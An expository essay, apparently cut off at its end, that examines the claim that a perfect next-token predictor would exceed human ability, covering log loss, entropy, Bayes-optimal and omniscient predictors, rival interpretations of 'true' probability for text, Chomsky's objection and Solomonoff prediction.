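# What "Perfect" Means in Claims About Ideal Next-Token Predictors

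## The claim about perfect prediction and how prediction is scored

A next-token predictor is a function that takes the text so far and gives a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin by training a neural network to do this on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. Many people infer that the network can at best match the people who wrote the text.

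Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in April 2023 that there is no such ceiling. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models), he asked readers to imagine predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He argued that the difficulty of this task doesn't stop at the level of the smartest person who wrote any of the text, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. A scientist writing a results section already has the results, and a reporter knows what happened that day, but the predictor has only the words up to that point. He also argued that predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a great deal of insight, even though making the mistake takes none. Another of his examples is a list of primes and their products, which is easy to write but very hard to predict.

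Commenters disputed what Yudkowsky meant by calling the task harder than being a human, and he endorsed a fairly modest reading. On that reading, a system that predicts text as well as a human does can still improve a lot. Training keeps rewarding that improvement, so it doesn't guarantee that the system will end up only as competent as a human. The argument about *perfect* predictors extends this to the limit, and concerns what a predictor would be like if it could not improve any further.

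Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, with the remark that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes "of which the text is a shadow". Sutskever had used a similar image a month earlier in a public conversation with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) quotes him as saying that the network learns a representation of the process that produced the text, "and that's a projection of the world". The transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), also has his best-known illustration, in which a detective is about to name the culprit on the last page of a novel and the task is to predict the next word.

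Sutskever's argument from there to superhuman ability differs from Yudkowsky's. In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a network that understood people well enough could extrapolate to a person with more insight than anyone who exists, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on extrapolating to such a person, because it holds that predicting ordinary text is hard enough to require superhuman ability.

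Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate his version with a hospital report in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The report describes a patient with sudden confusion and tremors and breaks off just before giving the patient's blood ammonia level. The doctor only had to write down the laboratory's result, but a predictor has to work out from the earlier text what that result is likely to have been. A newsletter post from July 2026, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, borrows the idea for a disease that no doctor yet understands. In its example, doctors record that bat farmers arrive with a cough and later develop a fever, and a predictor that keeps getting better at filling in "fever" ends up with a theory of the disease that the doctors lack.

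### Log loss

All of these examples turn on the predictor getting "better", so the scoring rule matters. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a standard set of definitions. There is a finite alphabet of tokens. A language model $q$ takes a string $s$ and a token $y$ and returns $q(y \mid s)$, the probability that $y$ comes next after $s$. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text:

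$$q(x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n) = q(x_1)\, q(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots q(x_n \mid x_1 \cdots x_{n-1}).$$

A next-token predictor therefore assigns a probability to every possible document, even though it only ever handles one token at a time.

The usual penalty for a prediction is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, 2 bits if it was 1/4, and 10 bits if it was 1/1,024. If the probability was 0, the loss is infinite. Many machine learning papers use natural logarithms instead and report the loss in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits.

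In the hospital example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that gives 70 percent probability to "elevated" and 20 percent to "normal", and spreads the rest over other words. The actual next word is "normal", so the predictor's loss is $-\log_2 0.2$, or 2.32 bits. If the word had been "elevated", the loss would have been 0.51 bits. Training then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made "normal" more probable.

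One such score says little about whether 70/20 was a sensible forecast. Patients like this one may well have raised ammonia seven times in ten, and this one happened not to. What training tries to lower is the average loss over a huge number of tokens. For documents of $n$ tokens drawn from the true distribution $p$, meaning the probabilities with which text is supposed to be generated, the average loss per token is

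$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(x_i \mid x_1 \cdots x_{i-1})\right].$$

Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, a low total here is equivalent to a high probability for the whole documents. Cao and Vempala prove that equivalence but point out that it ignores the computation required, which can be much lower for producing a plausible document than for predicting it token by token.

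### Entropy and excess loss

Suppose that after some stretch of text only three words are possible, and that their true probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A predictor that uses exactly those numbers loses 1 bit half of the time and 2 bits the other half, for an average of 1.5 bits. That average is the entropy of the next word. Other predictors do worse:

| Probabilities the predictor gives | Average loss (bits) | Excess over the entropy (bits) |
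|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 (the true ones) | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.085 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.822 | 0.322 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | infinite |

The predictor in the second row doesn't favour either word, which adds only 0.085 bits to its loss. The predictor in the third row favours the likelier word but scores worse because it gives that word too high a probability. Putting all the probability on the favourite is the worst policy of the four. Log loss scores the whole set of probabilities, so a predictor does best when its probabilities match the actual chances of each word.

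The gap in the last column is the excess loss, and it goes by the name of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to the predictor's. The general rule takes one line of algebra. For any single context,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\log q] = \mathbb{E}_p[-\log p] + \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\log \frac{p}{q}\right],$$

or in words: average loss = entropy + excess loss. Cao and Vempala prove the identity for whole documents, and so do Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, who draw the consequence that a model minimises its loss exactly when it minimises the KL divergence. Nothing in the identity is particular to language. *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), which applies next-token prediction to the sprays of particles that physicists call jets, uses the same split and labels the entropy the irreducible loss.

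The excess can never be negative. To see why, use natural logarithms and the fact that $\ln z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, with equality only at $z = 1$. Putting $z = q/p$ and summing over the possible tokens gives

$$-\text{excess} = \sum p \ln\frac{q}{p} \;\le\; \sum p\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right) = \sum q - \sum p \;\le\; 0.$$

Equality requires $q = p$ for every token, so the excess loss is zero only when the predictor's probabilities match the true ones in every context that can occur. No predictor can have an average loss below the entropy unless it has information that $p$ leaves out.

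### Why a perfect predictor still has a loss

A perfect predictor's average loss equals the entropy, which is above zero for most text. In the three-word example, the entropy is 1.5 bits, so 1.5 bits is the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. To have a loss of zero, a predictor would have to predict every token with certainty. By the identity above, this requires an entropy of zero, which happens only if the preceding text fixes every token that follows. Some text comes close, such as the later lines of a well-known prayer, but most text does not.

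Yudkowsky avoids this mistake in his own illustration. He imagines a person making up nonsense words and a mind that uses the earlier words, and perhaps the person's whole social media history, to assign a 20 percent probability to the next one being "mongo". If the word is "mongo", even this astonishing prediction incurs a loss of 2.32 bits. A predictor that considered a million invented words equally likely would lose about 20 bits on the same word, nearly 18 more.

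*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a small model in which a text ends by answering a factual question. With probability $\rho$ the text is truthful and gives the one correct answer, and otherwise it gives an answer drawn at random from a set $A$. A predictor that has memorised all the facts and can tell from the earlier text whether this one is truthful has zero loss on truthful texts and a loss of $\log |A|$ on the others, so its average loss is $(1-\rho)\log|A|$. With 1,024 possible answers and half of the texts truthful, that is 5 bits. A predictor that knows the same facts but doesn't use the earlier text to judge truthfulness can do no better than about 6 bits. Recognising the kind of text therefore reduces the loss by about one bit, and more knowledge about the questions cannot reduce the remaining five.

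Each of these two predictors is optimal for the information it uses. "The true probabilities" therefore always means the true probabilities *given some information*, which for a next-token predictor is usually the text so far.

### The argument in premises

With the scoring rule in place, the argument that a perfect predictor would surpass humans runs as follows.

1. Some human text depends on facts or computations that no human could work out from the text that comes before.
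2. On such text, reaching a lower loss takes the ability to work those facts or computations out.
3. A perfect predictor has the lowest possible loss.
4. So a perfect predictor has abilities that no human has.

The support for premise 1 consists of examples, namely the laboratory value, the day's news and the result of an experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares add a historical one in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent years in the late 1500s recording the positions of the planets, without discovering the laws that govern their motion. An AI predicting each entry in his journal could not observe the sky as he did, so it would do better the more accurately it could locate Mars, including on nights when Mars appears to move backwards. "Work out" in the premise need not mean certainty, since a forecast lowers the loss if it moves probability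 toward the correct answer.

Premise 2 ties the score to an ability. Mathematical writing shows the connection clearly, because the second half of an equation often follows from what precedes it, but a reader has to do the derivation to see how. Ranard (2026) built a test on this in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*. A model sees part of a technical paper and writes a forecast of the hidden end of an equation. A separate scoring model then assigns a next-token probability to the real ending, once with the forecast and once without it. If the forecast raises the probability, it carried information about the ending. Ranard compares this with controls in which the scorer gets a piece of recent context instead of a forecast, since extra text might help for reasons unrelated to working out the equation.

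The premises are about what a predictor can do and leave open how it does it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander draws a comparison with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making every human thought about reproduction. Next-token prediction is likewise the task that shaped the network, and the network may do ordinary arithmetic to get the next token right. Alexander also notes that developers train their models further after this stage, with fine-tuning and human feedback. The argument in its pure form is only about prediction and leaves out this later training.

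Premise 3 leaves "perfect" ambiguous because the "lowest possible" loss depends on which predictors are allowed. A perfect predictor could be the Bayes-optimal predictor, which gives each next token its true probability conditional on the text so far. It could be the best computable predictor, which is the best that a program could implement with no limit on time or memory. Or it could be the compute-limited optimum, which has the lowest loss among predictors that run within a stated limit on time, size or both. The Bayes-optimal predictor has no excess loss by definition, but a compute-limited optimum may have a lot.

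## The Bayes-optimal predictor and the true distribution of text

If $p$ is the true distribution over documents, the Bayes-optimal predictor gets its probability for each next token by a division:

$$p(y \mid x_1 \cdots x_t) = \frac{p(\text{the document begins } x_1 \cdots x_t\, y)}{p(\text{the document begins } x_1 \cdots x_t)}.$$

This is the best strategy only for a predictor that is given exactly the text so far. A predictor given less or more information has a different best strategy.

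Suppose half the sentences in a collection begin with "I" and half with "She". Each continues "never, ever, ever, ever" for dozens of words before "fiddle" or "fiddles", whichever agrees with the subject. Peter Norvig's *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* uses sentences like these to explain an objection that the linguist Noam Chomsky raised in 1957 to models with a short memory. A Bayes-optimal predictor given only the last ten words, all of them "ever", assigns each verb form a probability of 1/2 and has a loss of 1 bit on the verb, while a Bayes-optimal predictor also given the first word has no loss there.

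*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives a more ordinary example, in which a text mentions early on that "we" went to a nearby bar. Once that sentence falls outside the context, a three-course menu becomes a reasonable continuation. Real models also predict better with more context. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), a model's loss falls as earlier tokens accumulate. How much context is enough depends on the source. One artificial source in that paper always puts an even number of 1s between consecutive 0s. It has only two internal states, but no fixed window is long enough for it, because a window full of 1s doesn't show whether the length of the run so far is odd or even.

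### The omniscient predictor

The text so far is itself a narrow view of what led to the next word. The writer also has facts, plans and surroundings that never reach the page. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, writes $z$ for all of these circumstances and separates three distributions that people often run together. One is the distribution of the next token given both the text and $z$. The second is the distribution given the text alone, which averages the first over all the circumstances that the text leaves open:

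$$p_{\text{text}}(y \mid \text{text}) = \int p_{\text{full}}(y \mid \text{text}, z)\; p(z \mid \text{text})\, dz.$$

The third is a trained model's own distribution. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses $p_{\text{text}}$. A hypothetical omniscient predictor, which knows the state of the world, including the writer's brain, would use $p_{\text{full}}$.

The extra knowledge can only lower the entropy on average. The reduction has a name, the conditional mutual information between the next token and the circumstances:

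$$H(y \mid \text{text}) - H(y \mid \text{text}, z) = I(y; z \mid \text{text}) \ge 0.$$

If the forecast of 70 percent "elevated" and 20 percent "normal" gives the true probabilities, the next word has at least 1.16 bits of entropy for someone who has only the hospital report, though it has almost none for the doctor who wrote it. No reader can do better without evidence that the report doesn't contain.

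When the mutual information is zero, Corielli calls the text sufficient, because learning more about the circumstances would not change the prediction. He expects computer code to come closer to this than most writing, since earlier code, tests and error messages contain much of the relevant information. He argues that factual writing about the world usually falls further short. That seems right for the hospital report, where one line from the laboratory would resolve the uncertainty.

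### A source with two regimes

Corielli works out the difference in a very small example. A source with two regimes emits 0s and 1s. In one regime, each symbol is the opposite of the one before, and in the other, each is a fair coin toss. The predictor receives the symbols but not the regime.

Take first the simplest version, in which the source keeps one regime throughout. Both regimes are equally likely, and the first symbol is random in either. The predictor sees 0101. The alternating regime produces these four symbols with probability 1/2, since only the first was open, and the coin produces them with probability 1/16. By Bayes' rule,

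$$P(\text{alternating} \mid 0101) = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{16}} = \frac{8}{9}.$$

The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability $\tfrac89 + \tfrac19\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{17}{18}$, and its entropy is 0.31 bits. For a predictor that is given the regime, the entropy is 0 bits in the alternating case and 1 bit in the coin case, so the average is 1/9 of a bit, or about 0.11.

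| Regime at work | Probability given 0101 | Average loss from the symbols alone (bits) | Average loss with the regime known (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 8/9 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Coin | 1/9 | 2.13 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.31 | 0.11 |

Nearly all of the problem is in the second row, where the coin generates the symbols and the predictor gives a probability of 17/18 to something that happens half the time. Corielli's main theorem covers this case. He defines the "sufficiency gap" as the true entropy in the actual regime minus the entropy of the prediction, here 1 − 0.31 = 0.69 bits, and proves that it is positive whenever the coin generates the symbols and they have happened to alternate so far. He calls this result "false authority". The gap is easy to confuse with the 0.20 bits between the last two columns of the bottom row. Learning the regime makes the next symbol less certain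 if the coin is generating it, but more certain on average over both regimes.

"False authority" is a fair description of the coin row, but a better text-only predictor could not avoid it, because across all the times such a source begins 0101, the next symbol is 0 exactly 17 times in 18. A more cautious predictor that assigned probability 1/2 would do better under the coin but much worse in the alternating regime, and its loss would average 1 bit.

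In Corielli's own set-up, the regime can also switch. At each step it stays the same with a probability $\rho$ between 1/2 and 1, so the figure of 8/9 is the limit as $\rho$ approaches 1. With $\rho = 0.9$, the same four symbols give a 77 percent probability that the alternating regime will produce the next one. The entropy of that next symbol is then 0.51 bits, compared with an average of 0.23 bits for a predictor that knows which regime will produce it.

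Switching matters more as the text gets longer. If the regime is fixed, ten alternating symbols raise the probability of the alternating regime to 512/513, and a single repeated symbol rules it out. The text soon shows which regime holds, so knowing it in advance gives no lasting advantage. If the regime switches with $\rho = 0.9$, the probability of the alternating regime never exceeds about 82 percent, however long the alternation lasts, so the omniscient predictor never loses its advantage. Ordinary text presumably has hidden circumstances of both kinds. A few lines of a letter show what language it is in, but the writer keeps noticing and deciding things that the earlier lines don't contain.

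There are also Bayes-optimal predictors between these two extremes. Corielli adds a signal that names the regime correctly with probability $\gamma$, as a stand-in for a search result or a database query. Each value of $\gamma$ gives a different best prediction. Suppose that the regime is fixed and that the signal indicates the coin after 0101. If the signal is right 80 percent of the time, the alternating regime is still more likely, with probability 2/3. If it is right 90 percent of the time, that probability drops to 47 percent. The coin becomes more likely exactly when $\gamma$ exceeds 8/9, the probability that the text alone gave to the alternating regime.

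The text-only probabilities don't show how much such a signal would improve the forecast. A forecast of 17/18 could come from ignorance about the regime, as it does here, or from a source with only one regime that breaks its pattern at random one time in 18, in which case no further information would improve it.

### Whether text has a true distribution

In the two-regime example, the true distribution exists because Corielli specified it. Many papers on language models assume that text has one too. According to *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), a model with enough data, a sufficiently expressive architecture and proper training will converge to "the true conditional distribution". *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) refers to a "ground-truth language model" for any natural language, which it calls unknown and complex. Neither description explains what makes a probability for text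 true.

The definition of the true distribution matters because excess loss is the predictor's loss minus the true distribution's loss, and only the predictor's loss can be measured directly. Suppose that after a flood someone writes to a neighbour, "Your brother's canoe is still in our plum tree", and that nobody writes this sentence before or afterwards. A predictor that has read as far as "our" gives "plum" a probability of 1 percent. Its loss on that word is 6.64 bits, whatever the true probability was. Whether this was a bad forecast or a good one with an unlucky outcome depends on the true probability of "plum", and there are at least four accounts of what that is.

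### Physical chance

On the first account, the true probability is the physical chance of the event, given the complete state of the world just before it. Philosophers call this a propensity. Wikipedia's *Probability interpretations* lists propensity as one of the views that allow probabilities for a single case, and describes its main problem as "disputed concept".

By the time the writer has written "our", she has very probably settled on "plum", because she can see the canoe from the window. The chance of "plum" is then close to 1, the entropy is close to 0, and almost all of the 6.64 bits are excess. If the laws of nature are deterministic, every chance is exactly 0 or 1 and the entropy of all text is zero. If small random events in the brain sometimes change a word, some entropy remains, but nobody has measured how much.

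These are the omniscient predictor's probabilities. A comparison that Norvig makes for another purpose helps explain the difference. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure to its volume and temperature while ignoring the motion of individual molecules. It is a good predictor for someone who doesn't know where the molecules are. Similarly, the Bayes-optimal predictor is a good predictor for someone who doesn't know what the writer's neurons are doing.

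Deriving a text-only prediction from physical chance requires a weighted average over the states of the world that the text leaves open, with the weights given by $p(z \mid \text{text})$ in Corielli's formula. These weights can't be the chances at the moment of writing, because only one state is actual then. One could use chances from an earlier date, such as a year before the flood, when the sentence had only a tiny chance of being written. But each starting date gives different numbers, and in a deterministic world an earlier date doesn't help, because the chances were already 0 or 1. Physical chance therefore defines the omniscient predictor fairly well but leaves the Bayes-optimal one undefined.

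### A population of possible texts

The second account takes the weights from the population of all texts that might have been written. The true probability of "plum" is the share of those texts with this beginning that continue with "plum". A training set is then a sample from that population. The definitions in most machine learning papers fit this account, because in them documents are random draws from some $p$.

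It is hard to say which population of texts to use. Among all English texts that contain "is still in our", "plum" is very rarely the next word. It is less rare in letters between neighbours, and may be quite common in letters orchard owners write after a flood. In the narrowest class, which contains only the actual letter, its share is 1. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A frequency-based probability describes a class of cases, and any single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies.

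Adding texts that nobody wrote but somebody might have written gives every class plenty of members. But it doesn't determine the probabilities, because we would still need to specify how often each imaginary text would occur, which is what we were trying to work out in the first place.

Kolmogorov (1968) raises this problem for literature in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*. He accepts probabilities for a stream of congratulatory telegrams, which are numerous, largely unrelated and much alike. He then asks how much information *War and Peace* contains, and whether it is reasonable to treat the novel as one of a set of "possible novels" with a probability distribution over them. He also considers treating the novel as its own population, on the assumption that its scenes form a random sequence whose connections fade over a few pages. The frequencies within one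 long text could then stand in for probabilities, but the connections between scenes in *War and Peace* may not fade that quickly.

The fixed-regime source violates this assumption. Someone who has only one very long alternating sequence from it cannot tell that the source was equally likely to pick coin flips at the start. Frequencies within a text equal probabilities across texts only if the source's starting point eventually stops affecting its output, whereas an author's language, period and opinions affect the whole text.

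Kolmogorov also gives figures that show how much the choice of class can matter. He reports a count of all grammatical Russian texts that use only the words of one standard dictionary. The logarithm of that count is about 1.9 bits per character. He thinks the stylistic limits of a particular genre probably reduce this to 1.1 or 1.2 at most, a drop of more than a third. These figures treat every permitted text as equally likely, so they are upper limits on the entropy within each class.

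Under the population account, the answer for the canoe letter can be almost anything between 0 and 1, depending on the population chosen. The entropy is definite only once the population is fixed, and a perfect predictor is then perfect for that population. For example, a predictor that is Bayes-optimal for letters written after floods will have excess loss on English text in general.

### The corpus itself

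Everything people have written is a population that does exist, and *A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) builds on it. In the paper, the "ideal corpus" at any given time contains all the sequences of words people have used up to then. This corpus is finite, and the paper gives a theorem that a machine can calculate the true probability of any sentence from it.

Defining the true probabilities as the frequencies in the corpus removes the vagueness, but it also makes a predictor that has memorised the corpus optimal. The words "Your brother's canoe is still in our" occur once, followed by "plum", so the true probability of "plum" is 1 and the predictor that gave it 1 percent has 6.64 bits of excess loss. Defining the true probabilities as physical chances gave nearly the same result, for an unrelated reason.

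The entropy of text is tiny on this account. Suppose the corpus has a billion different documents, each equally likely. Identifying one takes $\log_2 10^9$, or about 30 bits, whatever its length. A memorising predictor incurs those 30 bits of loss over the first few words, which identify the document, and then predicts every remaining token with certainty. For a thousand-token document, this averages 0.03 bits per token.

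The predictor fails on the next letter somebody writes, because it gives probability zero to any sentence that isn't in the corpus. Its loss on such a sentence is infinite, even if the sentence only moves the canoe to a pear tree. Under this definition, the true probability of the sentence in the flood letter was also zero the day before the letter was written and positive a day later, although English had not changed. Developers want models to predict text outside the training set, so they can't have in mind a definition that makes pure memorisation perfect.

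### Chomsky's objection

Chomsky would have had a strong case against assigning probabilities to sentences if "probability" could only mean frequency in a corpus. Norvig quotes his 1969 claim that the "probability of a sentence" is "an entirely useless" notion "under any known interpretation of this term". In Norvig's reconstruction of the argument, a new sentence would have to have probability zero, yet people produce new sentences all the time.

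Chomsky observed in his best-known example, from 1957, that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in English. He concluded that any statistical model would rule both out on the same grounds, although only the first is grammatical. *Probabilistic syntax* (Manning, 2003) lists another of Chomsky's complaints, that probabilities reflect facts about the world as well as about language. "New York" is more frequent in text than "Dayton, Ohio", but for reasons unrelated to language.

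Statisticians reply that an unseen sentence need not get probability zero. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that it does so only if one estimates probabilities by relative frequencies in the sample, which overfits the sample. Smoothing methods reserve some probability for unseen events, and Alan Turing and I. J. Good had developed one before Chomsky wrote.

Pereira then tried the example. His model predicts each word from the one before it by way of 16 hidden classes:

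$$p(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \sum_{c=1}^{16} p(w_i \mid c)\, p(c \mid w_{i-1}).$$

A pair of words that never occurred together can still get a reasonable probability, because the first word makes certain classes likely and the second is common in one of them. After training on newspaper text, the model gave the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times the probability of its reversal. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, trained on books published between 1800 and 1954 to keep Chomsky's sentence out of the data, and got a ratio of about 10,000 to 1. According to Norvig, such models also give both sentences a far lower probability than "Effective green products sell well", a difference that a division into grammatical and ungrammatical cannot express.

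These results refute the claim that a statistical model must treat all unseen sentences alike, but they don't give a true probability for any unseen sentence. The two sentences differ by 17.6 bits in Pereira's model and 13.3 bits in Norvig's. Counting past sentences can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because both sentences have a count of zero. Each figure depends on the data and on the model's assumptions about how seen text bears on unseen text. Both models would also have given the canoe sentence a positive probability before anyone wrote it, though the two probabilities would almost certainly have differed.

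In *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, Hao (2025) argues that this was close to Chomsky's own point. In her reading, the "probability" he attacked was the frequency of whole sentences in a corpus, which language models have never used. He demanded a theory of induction that explains how a learner gets from the sentences it has met to the ones it hasn't. She sees no real disagreement, because all language models contain such a theory. Her reading may be generous to the 1957 claim about "any statistical model", which was false as stated, but it identifies what the true-distribution assumption leaves out, which is that data alone don't determine the probability of a new sentence.

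The complaint about New York applies less to next-token prediction, which doesn't require separating grammar from knowledge of the world. Log loss rewards predicting which city people write about just as it rewards predicting a plural verb after a plural subject. Anyone who wants to isolate grammar does have to separate the two, and *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) proposes to do so by comparing two sentences with the same message, only one of which is grammatical.

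The philosopher W. V. Quine answered Chomsky without using statistics. Chomsky had argued that the probability of his producing a given English sentence was indistinguishable from that of his producing a given Japanese one. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, replied that Chomsky had dropped the crucial words "in certain definable 'circumstances'". Sugar's solubility would also be a useless notion if it meant the probability of dissolving whether or not the sugar is in water. Quine had made the same point in an earlier reply, using the circumstance he preferred, in which a linguist puts a sentence to a speaker and waits for assent or dissent. In that case, it doesn't matter how rarely the speaker would say the sentence unprompted.

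Next-token prediction already has this conditional form. The chance that a random English text contains the canoe sentence is negligible, but we can sensibly ask how probable "plum" is after "Your brother's canoe is still in our". Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, recommends the same step for the reference-class problem in general. If conditional probability is the basic notion, different reference classes give different conditional probabilities rather than conflicting values for a single unconditional one. He concedes that we still need to know which of the many conditional probabilities should guide our reasoning. For a next-token predictor, the task settles this, because the condition is always the text so far. It is still unclear what makes any particular probability correct when only one text has ever begun that way.

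### Degrees of belief

On the fourth account, a probability is a person's degree of belief, not a fact about the world. Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* (1974) that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". *Probability does not exist part III* reprints the passage, in which he compares belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, the cosmic ether, and fairies and witches. For de Finetti, a person's degrees of belief have to be consistent with each other, but they don't have to match anything in the world.

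On this account a sentence that occurs once is no harder than any other. A reader who gives "plum" 1 percent and one who gives it 5 percent have different opinions, and they lose 6.64 and 4.32 bits when it appears. Each reader's entropy for the next word is the loss that reader expects. Kolmogorov describes tests at Moscow State University in which people guessed how literary texts continued, and the resulting entropy estimates ran from 0.9 to 1.4, depending on the guesser. The less successful guessers joked that the best one, N. G. Rychkov, was in telepathic contact with the authors. A guesser with better-informed beliefs could have beaten them from the text alone, without the omniscient predictor's information that telepathy would supply.

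If true probabilities are degrees of belief, however, every consistent predictor counts as "perfect". Measured against its own beliefs, it never has any excess loss, so it is Bayes-optimal. The reader who gave "plum" 1 percent had a loss of 6.64 bits but no excess loss. A reader who gave it one in a billion would have had a loss of about 30 bits, and still no excess loss.

Two predictors can be compared without assuming a true distribution. If both read the same million tokens and one has an average loss of 3.0 bits per token and the other 3.1, the first did better on that text, whatever probability is. But without a true distribution, there is no fixed reference for measuring how far either predictor is from perfect.

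Shared evidence can bring observers with different starting probabilities closer to agreement. Suppose two observers watch the fixed-regime source, and one initially gives the alternating regime a probability of 50 percent while the other gives it 1 percent. After twenty alternating symbols, both give it more than 99.9 percent, and their forecasts for the next symbol are almost identical. An observer who started at exactly zero would stay there however long the alternation continued. Corielli excludes this case by explicitly assuming that the alternating regime keeps some positive probability. For text, the corresponding requirement is that a predictor start by giving some weight to every process that might have produced the text, or at least to every such process that a computer program could capture.

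## The best computable predictor

A predictor is computable if a program can take the text so far, a possible next token and a level of precision, and return the token's probability to that precision after finitely many steps. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses the true probabilities even if no program could calculate them, so allowing only computable predictors might raise the lowest achievable loss.

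### When a program can calculate the true distribution

Suppose text has a true distribution $p$, and a program can calculate the probability $p(s)$ that a document begins with any given string $s$. After $s$, the Bayes-optimal predictor gives the next token $y$ a probability of $p(sy)/p(s)$. Tom Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, points out that this ratio is also computable. A program can approximate $p(sy)$ and $p(s)$ more and more closely until it establishes that $p(s)$ is above zero, then continue until the quotient is precise enough. If $p(s)$ were exactly zero, the program might run forever, but beginnings with probability zero don't affect the average loss.

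If the true distribution is computable, the best computable predictor is the Bayes-optimal predictor, and its excess loss is zero. Even with unlimited computing time, its expected loss can't fall below the entropy, because calculation can't supply the laboratory result missing from the hospital report.

The definition of a computable predictor sets no limit on running time, so the calculation may be extremely long. Imagine a program that simulates a writer, uses 300 coin tosses for its randomness and always produces a short note. A second program can predict the notes by trying all $2^{300}$ sequences of tosses, counting how many produce a note that begins with $s$ and how many of those continue with $y$. That takes about $2 \times 10^{90}$ runs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

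### Learning an unknown distribution

The programs above have the true distribution built in. Nobody knows the true distribution of text, so a real predictor has to learn what it can from the text, and part of its excess loss comes from having to learn.

The fixed-regime source of 0s and 1s shows how large that excess loss is. Suppose the source is alternating and a learner starts by assigning equal probability to the two regimes. A predictor given the correct regime has no loss after the first symbol, so all of the learner's loss from the second symbol on is excess.

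| Symbol | Probability the learner gives it | Excess loss (bits) | Total so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 3/4 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| 3rd | 5/6 | 0.263 | 0.678 |
| 4th | 9/10 | 0.152 | 0.830 |
| 5th | 17/18 | 0.082 | 0.913 |
| 6th | 33/34 | 0.043 | 0.956 |

The total excess approaches 1 bit but never goes above it. This limit equals $-\log_2 \tfrac12$ because the learner initially gives the correct regime half of the weight. If the learner instead gave it 1 percent, the total excess could be up to 6.64 bits, and if it gave it zero, the total excess would have no limit.

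The same reasoning works for any list of candidate distributions $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ with positive initial weights $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ that add up to 1. The learner uses the mixture $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i(x)$. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so $\xi(x) \ge w_i\, \mu_i(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w_i}.$$

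The left side is the learner's total loss on the text $x$. The first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor that used $\mu_i$ from the start. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, emphasises that the inequality holds for each individual text, not just on average.

### The Solomonoff predictor

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting with a mixture of all the distributions a program could generate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026), each distribution $\mu$ that a program can generate from fair coin tosses has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}/Z$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program and $Z$ is the sum of $2^{-K}$ over all the distributions. No program in the programming language used is the beginning of another, so $Z$ is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality, and each weight is therefore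 at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

Putting that weight into the inequality shows that the Solomonoff predictor's total loss on any text exceeds the true distribution's by at most $K(p)$ bits. Averaging over texts from the true distribution, and splitting the total token by token, gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{excess loss on token } t\right] \;\le\; K(p).$$

For example, if the shortest program for the distribution of text is one billion bits long (125 megabytes), the total excess is at most one billion bits, however many tokens are predicted. The average excess is therefore at most 0.0001 bits per token over ten trillion tokens, and at most half that over twenty trillion.

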